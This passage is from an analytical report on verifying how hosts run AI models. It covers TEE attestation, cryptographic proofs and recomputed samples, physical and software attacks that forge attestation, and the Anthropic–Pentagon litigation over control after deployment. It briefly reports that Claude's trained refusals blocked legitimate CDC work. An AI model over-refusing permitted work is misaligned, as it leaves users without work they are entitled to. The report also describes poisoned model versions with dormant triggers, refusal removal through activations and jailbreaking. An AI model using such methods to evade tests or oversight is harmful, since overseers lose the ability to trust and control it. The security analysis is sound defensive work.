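| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Open-source images, reproducible builds and an attestation result | Intel's service, the chips and closed firmware |

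Smaller companies offer similar services. Tinfoil runs every model in a TEE, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). OpenPCC is an open-source framework for private inference (InfoQ, 2025).

The published designs differ on how much code the parties should see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that everyone involved must be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE. NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed files and measurements without unrestricted access to each other's code, and reserves source review for the most sensitive deployments. NVIDIA's approach is easier for companies with trade secrets, but the hospital could be left able to verify only that the code matches an agreed hash, and would have to trust others about what the code does.

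### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and instructions between chips, because the machine has to encrypt each transfer.

Asad and Grunseid found that, for a small model on one B200, each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM sends about 185 of these instructions for each step of text generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Measured output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Because the delay is the same however many users share a step, a busier server loses proportionally less throughput. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the penalty shrinks as batches grow.

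Results vary mainly with the software and the workload. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested a demanding case, in which a server keeps loading different models onto its GPU, and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means that turning protection on reduced throughput by 31–41%.

| Measurement | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, model with 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% |
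| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, short replies | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, gpt-oss-120b at a limited request rate | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, four other models under heavier load | 13–28% |
| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | Frequent switching between models | 31–41% |

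Much of the loss is avoidable. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of it. They also cut the time to load gpt-oss-120b in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4 by rewriting the loader.

The exact percentages are uncertain because NVIDIA sells the hardware, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. But all three sources found that well-chosen settings remove a large part of the performance loss. A host that serves one model to many users will probably lose a few per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) advises hosts to measure the loss for each model rather than assume one figure for all.

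### Cryptographic proofs and recomputed samples

A zero-knowledge proof would let a host show that it calculated a reply correctly, without special hardware and without revealing the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights but keeps them secret. It then attaches a proof to each reply. In the formulation that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) uses, the customer runs

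Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

where A is the model's architecture, x is the input, y is the output, Com(W) is the commitment to the weights W, and π is the proof. The check succeeds when some set of weights matches the commitment and makes A produce y from x.

This is stronger evidence about a particular reply than an attestation is, because it concerns the calculation itself. A host could not secretly add a system prompt if x contained the full sequence of tokens and the customer knew what that sequence should be. The customer also needs to know that the commitment refers to the model the developer tested, for example because the developer published the commitment. In some systems, parts of the service may also fall outside the proof.

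Cryptographic proofs currently take too long to generate for ordinary use. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that zkLLM can handle models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 replies would take more than ten days on one machine. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter scheme, in which the host commits to the model's parameters and intermediate values and an auditor checks only a few of them.

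Another option is to recompute a sample of the replies. In TOPLOC, the host sends a compact hash of the model's internal values with each reply. An auditor with the reference weights runs the same prompt and compares the results. According to *From Models to Services*, the hashes tolerate harmless numerical differences between machines but expose a change of model, prompt or precision. That would help auditors detect 8-bit copies, which are hard to catch with black-box audits.

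Sampling also works against a host that cheats only occasionally. If a host cheats on a share s of its requests, and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of checking at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s = 5% and k = 100, the chance is 99.4%. The host must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check, or it could handle only those honestly. The auditor needs the prompts as well as the weights. For a closed model, the developer probably has to do the checking, and the hospital would have to show the developer patients' records or let it rerun the requests in another TEE.

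| Method | What it can establish | Cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Approved software started on genuine hardware | A few per cent of throughput with tuned software | The chip makers, and whoever approved the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular reply came from the committed weights | Up to 15 minutes per reply for a 13-billion-parameter model | A commitment linked to the tested model |
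| Recomputed sample | The sampled replies came from the reference model, prompt and precision | A second run of each sampled request | Reference weights, the prompts and unpredictable sampling |

Attestation, cryptographic proofs and recomputation all need the host's cooperation. Only attestation also controls access to the weights, because the developer can withhold the key that decrypts them. It also seems the most practical for closed models, at least until proofs take much less computation. Recomputation looks better suited to open models, since any auditor can download the weights.

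### From approved code to safe behaviour

An attestation supports a narrow claim, that genuine hardware loaded software with a particular measurement. Someone who wants to conclude that the model behaved as safely as it did in the developer's tests also has to accept several premises:

- The evidence covers everything that can change the replies, including the weights, chat template, system prompt, adapters and sampling settings.
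- The approved software has no hidden functions or serious bugs.
- Nobody changes the software after it starts.
- The developer tested this configuration, and the results predict how the model behaves with real users.
- The hardware's signing key is still secret, even though the host has physical access to the machine.

Configuration is easy to leave out of the measurement. NVIDIA warns that settings supplied by cluster-management software remain untrusted unless the deployment delivers them as sealed secrets. If an image reads its system prompt from an unsealed setting, the host can rewrite the prompt without changing the measurement. The developer can prevent this by putting the prompt, template and sampling limits inside the image.

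A matching measurement, like a valid signature, does not show that the software is safe. Somebody still has to examine the code, and even careful examination can miss errors. Anthropic's compiler error of August 2025 was in software Anthropic had approved, so every attestation would have matched.

Attestation also provides little evidence about what happens after start-up, which is typically the only time it is performed, according to NVIDIA. An intruder who later exploited a flaw in the inference engine could attach a hook in memory without changing the start-up measurement. Repeating the check would help if the intruder had loaded a new file and the system had recorded it, but probably not if they had changed only the running program.

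Imamura proposes a way to connect the software to its test results. A program inside a TEE tests the model on a benchmark and produces a signed certificate containing the test settings, the score and a hash of the weights. The customer compares that hash with the one in the host's attestation. If they match, the customer knows the host is running the weights that produced the score, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the weights.

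Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many tests and publish only the good results. To prevent this, customers would have to say in advance which tests they require. So far, Imamura has built only a prototype that scans Python code for security problems, not one that tests a language model. A certificate for the weights would also leave the first premise unproven, because the host might use a different template or system prompt from those used in the test. No certificate can show that a benchmark predicts how a model will behave in a real hospital.

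Where the premises hold, attestation can enforce safeguards that a host could otherwise remove. A developer could put its filters inside the approved image, leave out any way to attach hooks, and release the key only to that image. The host would then have to run the safeguards to run the model. This works only for closed models, because anyone can run open weights without a key.

Google's system shows that filters and TEEs are compatible. It sends each reply through safety modules that run in their own TEEs and check the reply against Google's policies.

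Most designs aim first to keep weights and data confidential, which can conflict with safety. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program in the TEE to do nothing with the data that inference doesn't strictly require. A strict reading would rule out keeping records to detect misuse. In NVIDIA's architecture, the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs, and the customer decides what to log. A developer that wants to detect best-of-N jailbreaking would have to compare requests inside the TEE or persuade the customer to compare them.

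Confidential mode also makes faults harder to find. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's GPUs disable detailed profiling and some timing functions in this mode so that nobody can use them to extract secrets. Engineers looking for a bug like Anthropic's compiler error inside a TEE would therefore have fewer tools.

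## Physical attacks on attestation hardware

Hardware attestation depends on the machine's signing key staying secret and on the processor signing true measurements. A host that owns a server can open it and attach equipment. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such equipment can make unprotected or altered software pass attestation. The parts for their newest device cost $159.

### Four attacks on server memory

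The attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to memory, so the data an attacker captures with an interposer should be useless.

WireTap and Battering RAM came first, in autumn 2025, and worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines, The Hacker News reported on October 1. Battering RAM extracted secrets by interfering with memory rather than only observing it. Among Intel's products, both attacks affected only third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), so newer servers still seemed safe.

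In *TEE.fail*, disclosed on October 28, 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They report that their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They recovered attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With one of these keys, they could sign a report claiming that any software was running in a genuine TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text.

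Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. The applications still passed NVIDIA's check without the researchers having to break the GPU, because the GPU's protection relies on the processor's TEE and the researchers could already forge the processor's report.

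In the hospital example from the previous section, a forged report would cause the developer's key management system to give the cloud company the key to the weights. The hospital's software would encrypt patients' records with a public key for which the cloud company held the private key, so the company could decrypt them. The company could also quantize the model or attach a hook to it, and the attestation would still match.

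Protecting only the attestation key better would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret directly from an application's TEE on the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the network's master key. The key that decrypts a model's weights is a similarly short secret.

A newer attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require stealing a key. It uses an interposer that discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Intel's and AMD's server TEEs can't detect this because they don't check how recent the data is. On Intel TDX, the researchers launched their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report with the false measurement. In TDX's default mode, they also read another virtual machine's memory and restored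 it afterwards, leaving the victim no sign of tampering. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers forged the attestation on Intel.

DDRop is also harder to notice. Its interposer runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down. Installing it takes minutes, and the attack then happens entirely in software. The attacker must already control the server's software, as a host normally does. The researchers have released their designs, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), so a copycat would avoid most of the development cost.

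### What the manufacturers promise

The researchers told Intel about TEE.fail in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, months before it became public, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its position that such attacks are out of scope, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes them too.

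Intel (2026) has since specified more precisely what its memory protection covers. TDX defaults to a mode called logical integrity and offers an optional cryptographic integrity mode, which attaches a check value to each piece of data.

| Threat | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, changes or replays memory | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads memory | Partly protected | Partly protected |
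| Physical attacker changes memory | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays old data | Not protected | Not protected |

This is a weaker promise than the one in an earlier white paper on TDX, where Intel claimed some defence against physical attackers who capture, modify or relocate memory contents, and excluded only replay.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists whoever physically hosts the machine among the parties a customer has to trust, and argues that the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. Schneier (2025) disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

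The manufacturers' position makes sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud company but worries about intruders or a rogue administrator working remotely. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that such a customer has a contract and can sue. The position makes much less sense when the customer suspects the host, which owns the building. That customer wanted attestation because they could not rely on the host's word, yet they must still rely on it that nobody has opened the server.

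The TEE still makes cheating harder for that host, because someone has to tamper with the machine deliberately and other staff may notice. A cloud company would also risk its business if a technician revealed the tampering. A company with a closed model worth billions of dollars on a single server in a locked room has fewer witnesses and more to gain.

Theft of weights is particularly hard to contain because a leak from one site is enough to expose them, and stopping shipments afterwards would not recover the stolen copy. Suppose a developer ships encrypted weights to 20 customer sites, and each site independently has a 2% chance of a successful physical attack. The chance that at least one site leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

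### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation gives the same result for a server in a guarded data centre as for one in a garage, so several projects add a signed statement about who owns the machine.

The owner reads a unique identifier from each processor's attestation evidence or certificates and signs a certificate for it. When checking an attestation, a customer compares the identifier in the manufacturer's evidence with the one in the owner's certificate. A server in someone's garage fails this check because no trusted owner has signed for its processor. A key stolen from that server doesn't help an attacker either, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the same unsigned identifier.

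*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version that any organisation can run for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It added about 5 milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel hardware. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), works only on Intel processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes the format and lists open-source tools for creating and checking these endorsements. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) instead describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which links the TEE's attestation to a TPM (a separate security chip or its software equivalent) whose key the data centre certifies.

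| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Other organisations probably can't use it |
| Intel's POE | The owner, or another party signing for it | Works only with Intel's TEEs |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Only a prototype so far |
| DCEA | The data centre's owner, through a TPM | Each TPM check takes about 300–550 milliseconds |
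| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a joint register | Registration needs physical witnesses and a majority vote |

DCEA is slower, but it also provides evidence about the software underneath the TEE. Flashbots, which helped design DCEA, notes that POE establishes who owns a machine but not which hypervisor it runs.

Location checks could also help with a related weakness in attested connections. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None prevented an attack in which a customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The problem affects Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. Sakurai argues that proof of ownership would remove most of the danger, because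 the attacker would need a machine they could physically tamper with.

All these schemes depend on accurate records. An endorsed server that is stolen but not reset can keep producing valid "cloud" attestations until the endorsement expires or the owner revokes it. Intel's tool sets the endorsement's lifetime to five years by default, but Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep it short. A dishonest data centre could also pass endorsed machines to an accomplice.

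The schemes help least when the host is the suspected attacker, because a certificate signed by that host shows only that the server is in the host's building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having a third party certify the location, which is necessary in this case. The certificate would have to cover who can enter the server room as well as the address, since De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get access. Guarding the building offers little protection against a government that can order the guards to let it in.

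### Inspection, revocation and newer hardware

An inspector can look for an interposer, seal the server and check the seal later. This works better against DDRop, which needs its device in place during the attack, than against key theft, because an attacker can remove the equipment and still use the stolen key. The attacker may also have stolen the key before the server arrived. Elod raises this problem in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, using second-hand processors as an example. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset whenever a machine changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new identity and makes old endorsements useless. Sakurai suggests that organisations also reset machines when they deploy them.

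Schemes that rely on a TPM must also protect that chip's wiring. In May 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry standards body behind TPMs, drafted *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*. The guidance covers interposers between a processor and a separate TPM chip, but not main memory.

If someone discovers that a machine has leaked its key, the manufacturer can revoke the machine's certificate, and the owner can revoke its own endorsement without waiting for the manufacturer. But someone has to notice the leak first, and the Intel machines in TEE.fail had the best possible attestation status. DDRop leaves no stolen key to find, so a verifier would need some other reason to distrust the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter approach that accepts only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are adopting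 location checks or such lists.

New hardware could remove the weakness, but Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption engine in current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. SGX on personal computers used stronger encryption that varied with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that protection in server versions so that they could cover up to a terabyte. Programs can vary sensitive data themselves each time they write it, but this uses extra memory.

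The changes Intel and AMD made in 2026 do not fully protect attestation from physical attacks. Intel's optional integrity mode limits what DDRop can do to other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker can still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, adding trusted connections to other devices and quantum-resistant encryption. Neither addition would stop an attacker from replaying old memory. AMD responded to an earlier attack, BadRAM, with firmware that checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and reports the check in its attestations. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant chips, but TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes them as part of the Versal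 line, which is separate from AMD's EPYC server processors.

### Attacks that need only software

Some hosts can defeat a TEE without physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software on AMD processors can recover data from protected virtual machines. Researchers claimed that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data on Intel TDX by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance for code inside the TEE.

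Manufacturers treat flaws like these differently from physical attacks because they do promise protection against a hostile hypervisor. They can often fix the flaws with new firmware or microcode. Attestation reports include the version numbers, so a careful verifier can refuse machines without the fix. Before a fix exists, though, a host operator who knows about such a flaw may be able to do the same damage as one with an interposer.

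### Which adversaries attestation still stops

Attestation remains effective against a remote intruder who takes over the operating system or hypervisor. Such an intruder cannot install an interposer, so on a fully updated machine the weights and prompts should stay encrypted. Attestation does not protect against an intruder who breaks into the inference engine inside the TEE, as the flaws in vLLM showed.

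Attestation also works well against careless operators, who have no reason to forge the report. If an operator loads an outdated image or the wrong build, the developer's system withholds the key, provided the measurement covers the part that changed.

Attestation can also stop a third adversary, a dishonest host without physical access. Many independent hosts rent servers in another company's data centre, so they control the software but not the building. A location endorsement from the data centre's owner stops such a host from quietly moving the work to its own machine. The customer then has to trust the data centre's owner and hope that the host doesn't know of an unpatched software flaw.

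Attestation mainly makes it harder for a host that owns the building to steal the weights without getting caught. A developer that would not trust such a host with readable weights should not send it encrypted weights and their key either, unless an independent party controls access to the servers.

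## What the Anthropic and Pentagon litigation shows about control after deployment

The attacks in the previous section matter to a developer that distrusts its host, but a customer can also distrust the developer. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because it feared the company might interfere with copies of Claude running on the military's own secure networks. Anthropic sued, so both sides had to tell judges what a developer can still do to a model after handing it over.

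The Department had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. It gets Claude Gov through cloud providers and defence contractors. Anthropic's terms barred use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to a designation under one of those laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

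| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person, as the majority read it |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Department, 2 to 1, September 25 |

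The different wording explains much of the courts' disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts also disagreed about whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its public statements, but that question doesn't affect who controls the model.

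The second designation remains in effect for now, but neither case is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

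The evidence looks different for the copy already running, the next version, and the uses that the contract permits.

| Control over | What Anthropic can do | What the Department can do |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Nothing, by its account, unless the Department lets its engineers in | Keep running it, restrict it or switch it off |
| The next version | Decide how to train it and whether to supply it | Test it and refuse to install it |
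| Permitted use | Set contract terms and train the model to refuse some requests | Accept the terms, negotiate or choose another supplier |

### The copy already running

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has no back door into a deployed model and no remote off switch. It said that its staff cannot log in to a government system to change or disable Claude, and that it cannot push out changes the Department hasn't approved. The brief describes a deployed model as static, meaning it does not change or degrade on its own. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California adds that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts. It also explains that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one.

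The Department's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and cited the company's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also feared "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Michael doubted Anthropic's willingness to keep the software working, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record say that the company raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that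 the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it. The incident gives the Department some reason to question Anthropic's intentions, but it is not evidence that the company had any means of acting on them.

In California, the Department gradually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off after deployment. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do so before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By summer, the Department's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". The court took this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded.

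Most of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not neutral. But the Department and its contractors run the machines, so they were well placed to find a remote connection if one existed, and the Department offered the court no evidence of one. That makes Anthropic's account fairly convincing, though no independent expert seems to have inspected the system for either court.

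In the D.C. case, the Department continued to argue that Anthropic could affect a model after delivery, and Michael's declaration mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. Anthropic's claim is therefore best understood to be that it has no access without the customer's permission. An engineer given access to fix a problem could presumably also cause one, as could any other contractor's engineer.

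Michael's concern about drift seems mistaken, at least for a copy with fixed weights, which does not learn from new data unless someone trains it further. Its behaviour can still change if someone edits the system prompt, replaces the chat template or rounds the weights, as the earlier experiments showed. On the military's networks, however, the Department and its contractors are the ones who can make those changes.

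The Department's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sudden sabotage. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months after the designation. Anthropic argued that this would be unthinkable if the Department expected sabotage. The argument has some force, although the Department may have had no replacement ready.

### The next version

Fixing a model's weights stops the developer from changing it later but doesn't reveal what the developer put into it before delivery. The Department's fallback argument was that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a new version, and the military would then install the "poisoned" version itself.

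The Department has a chance to catch such a flaw before each new Claude model goes into use. The Department and outside cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The California court noted that the Department controls when any future model goes live and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability.

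That finding reflects what the Department failed to prove, so it does not show that the tests work. The altered chat templates and the quantization attack described earlier both stayed dormant until a particular trigger activated them, and a determined developer could plausibly get something similar past a test that uses only realistic prompts.

There is no sign that Anthropic has tried to supply a poisoned version of Claude. The Department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any. It also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The possibility of a poisoned version is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models carefully, but little reason to single out Anthropic unless the Department has separate grounds to think Anthropic is more likely to supply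 one.

The D.C. Circuit's majority focused more on Anthropic's open influence over Claude than on secret flaws. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no off switch, Judge Gregory Katsas replied in the majority opinion that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. He wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A copy that nobody can alter will keep working but fall behind newer models. The military will want replacements, and each one gives Anthropic another chance to decide what Claude will and won't do.

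The Department's dependence on Anthropic for new versions is the best argument in either case that a developer keeps some control after deployment. The Department can reject a version it dislikes, but it cannot train a better Claude itself. Anthropic can also stop supplying new versions without changing the copies already in use. However, the Department would depend similarly on any company that sells closed models. It could reduce that dependence by using open-weight models, which it could train further, or by keeping several suppliers.

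Training also gives a developer less precise control than the word "guardrails" suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason for a military to be cautious about relying on a model, but it also makes it less likely that Anthropic could plan a refusal for a particular moment in an operation. Training changes what a model tends to do, and the developer may be as surprised as the customer by what it does in an unfamiliar situation.

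Anthropic argued that the Department could have handled any remaining risk with narrower measures, such as acceptance criteria for new models or limits on particular missions. The majority held that Hegseth was entitled to choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Courts defer considerably to the government on national security, and the majority asked whether the Department had enough support for its conclusion, without finding that testing would have failed.

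### Permitted use

The dispute started over what the Department could use Claude for, and Anthropic's power over that use was mostly legal. The California court described the usage policy for the Department as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The Department's platform partners had accepted a version that was already looser than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. If a military unit had broken one of the two remaining rules, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.

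Michael nevertheless accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said that at a December 2025 meeting, its leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the rules. Anthropic denied wanting a veto and proposed contract language disclaiming one. Even if Michael's account is right, a refusal over the phone would not have stopped the software. It would have mattered because the Department meant to keep its contract or feared the consequences of breaking it.

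Anthropic can also limit use through training, and those limits still apply when the model runs on an isolated network. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. According to the California record, the ordinary commercial model refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. Claude Gov is trained to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse.

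Trained refusals are a crude way to enforce a contract. Anthropic has to set them before delivery and cannot make an exception for one operation afterwards. They may block legitimate work, as apparently happened at the CDC, and miss a prohibited use if each request looks harmless on its own. They also depend on the host's cooperation, because a host with access to Claude's activations might be able to remove the refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did with open models.

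The two courts differed on when a supplier's contract terms can amount to a security threat. The California court held that the statute before it targeted covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit's majority read the one before it more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

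Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and argued that the word should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

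The majority's view has practical appeal because a model that refuses at a critical moment does the same damage to a commander whatever the developer's reasons. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But Henderson's distinction matters for security, because a customer can read an open restriction, test for it and choose another supplier before an operation begins, but cannot plan around one the developer has hidden.

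The majority's reading could also discourage some technical protections. For example, a developer might require a customer's machines to renew their decryption key every month, so that stolen weights would be harder to use. The developer could then disable the model by withholding the next key. If "deny" covers any refusal to allow something, a military customer could presumably treat that arrangement as a supply chain risk, even if its only purpose was to prevent theft.

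### What Anthropic cannot monitor or repair

Anthropic's lack of access helped it argue that it posed no threat, but it also removes protections the company provides elsewhere. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If nobody at the Department or its contractors reviews them, a pattern of misuse could continue unnoticed.

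This matters particularly when the attacker is an insider. Anthropic could spot best-of-N jailbreaking on its own service and suspend the user's account, but it would not know about an employee who tried the same thing on the Department's network.

Repairs are slow for the same reason. Anthropic needed weeks to trace the faults in Claude in August 2025, even though it ran most of the affected machines. If a similar fault appeared on an isolated network, somebody there would have to notice it, rule out ordinary variation and describe it to Anthropic without revealing classified prompts. The host could fix a bug in the inference engine without a new model, but if the fault were in the weights, Anthropic would have to train a replacement that passed the Department's tests.

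Anthropic also gets little evidence about whether its restrictions are sensible. It opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The best evidence of Claude's reliability in military work would be its record on the Department's own systems, but Anthropic learns about that record only through feedback the Department chooses to give.

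The Department could restore some of this oversight without letting Anthropic alter the model in use. It could send the company summaries of the risk scores over a one-way connection so that it could spot misuse, or let cleared Anthropic engineers diagnose faults on a separate copy of the model. The Department would have to decide how much about its classified work to share with a supplier it had called hostile.

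## What laws, licences and contracts ask of hosts

Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude mainly by contract, and most other developers control their hosts the same way, if at all. By late 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws on advanced AI models, but nearly all the duties in these laws fall on developers. A host can usually quantize a model, change its chat template or attach a hook without taking on any of these duties.

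| Rule | Whom it binds | Quantizing by a host | Changes to the prompt, template or engine | Misdescribing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The provider, usually the developer | Almost never creates duties | Almost never creates duties | Covers the provider's documentation, not a host's advertising |
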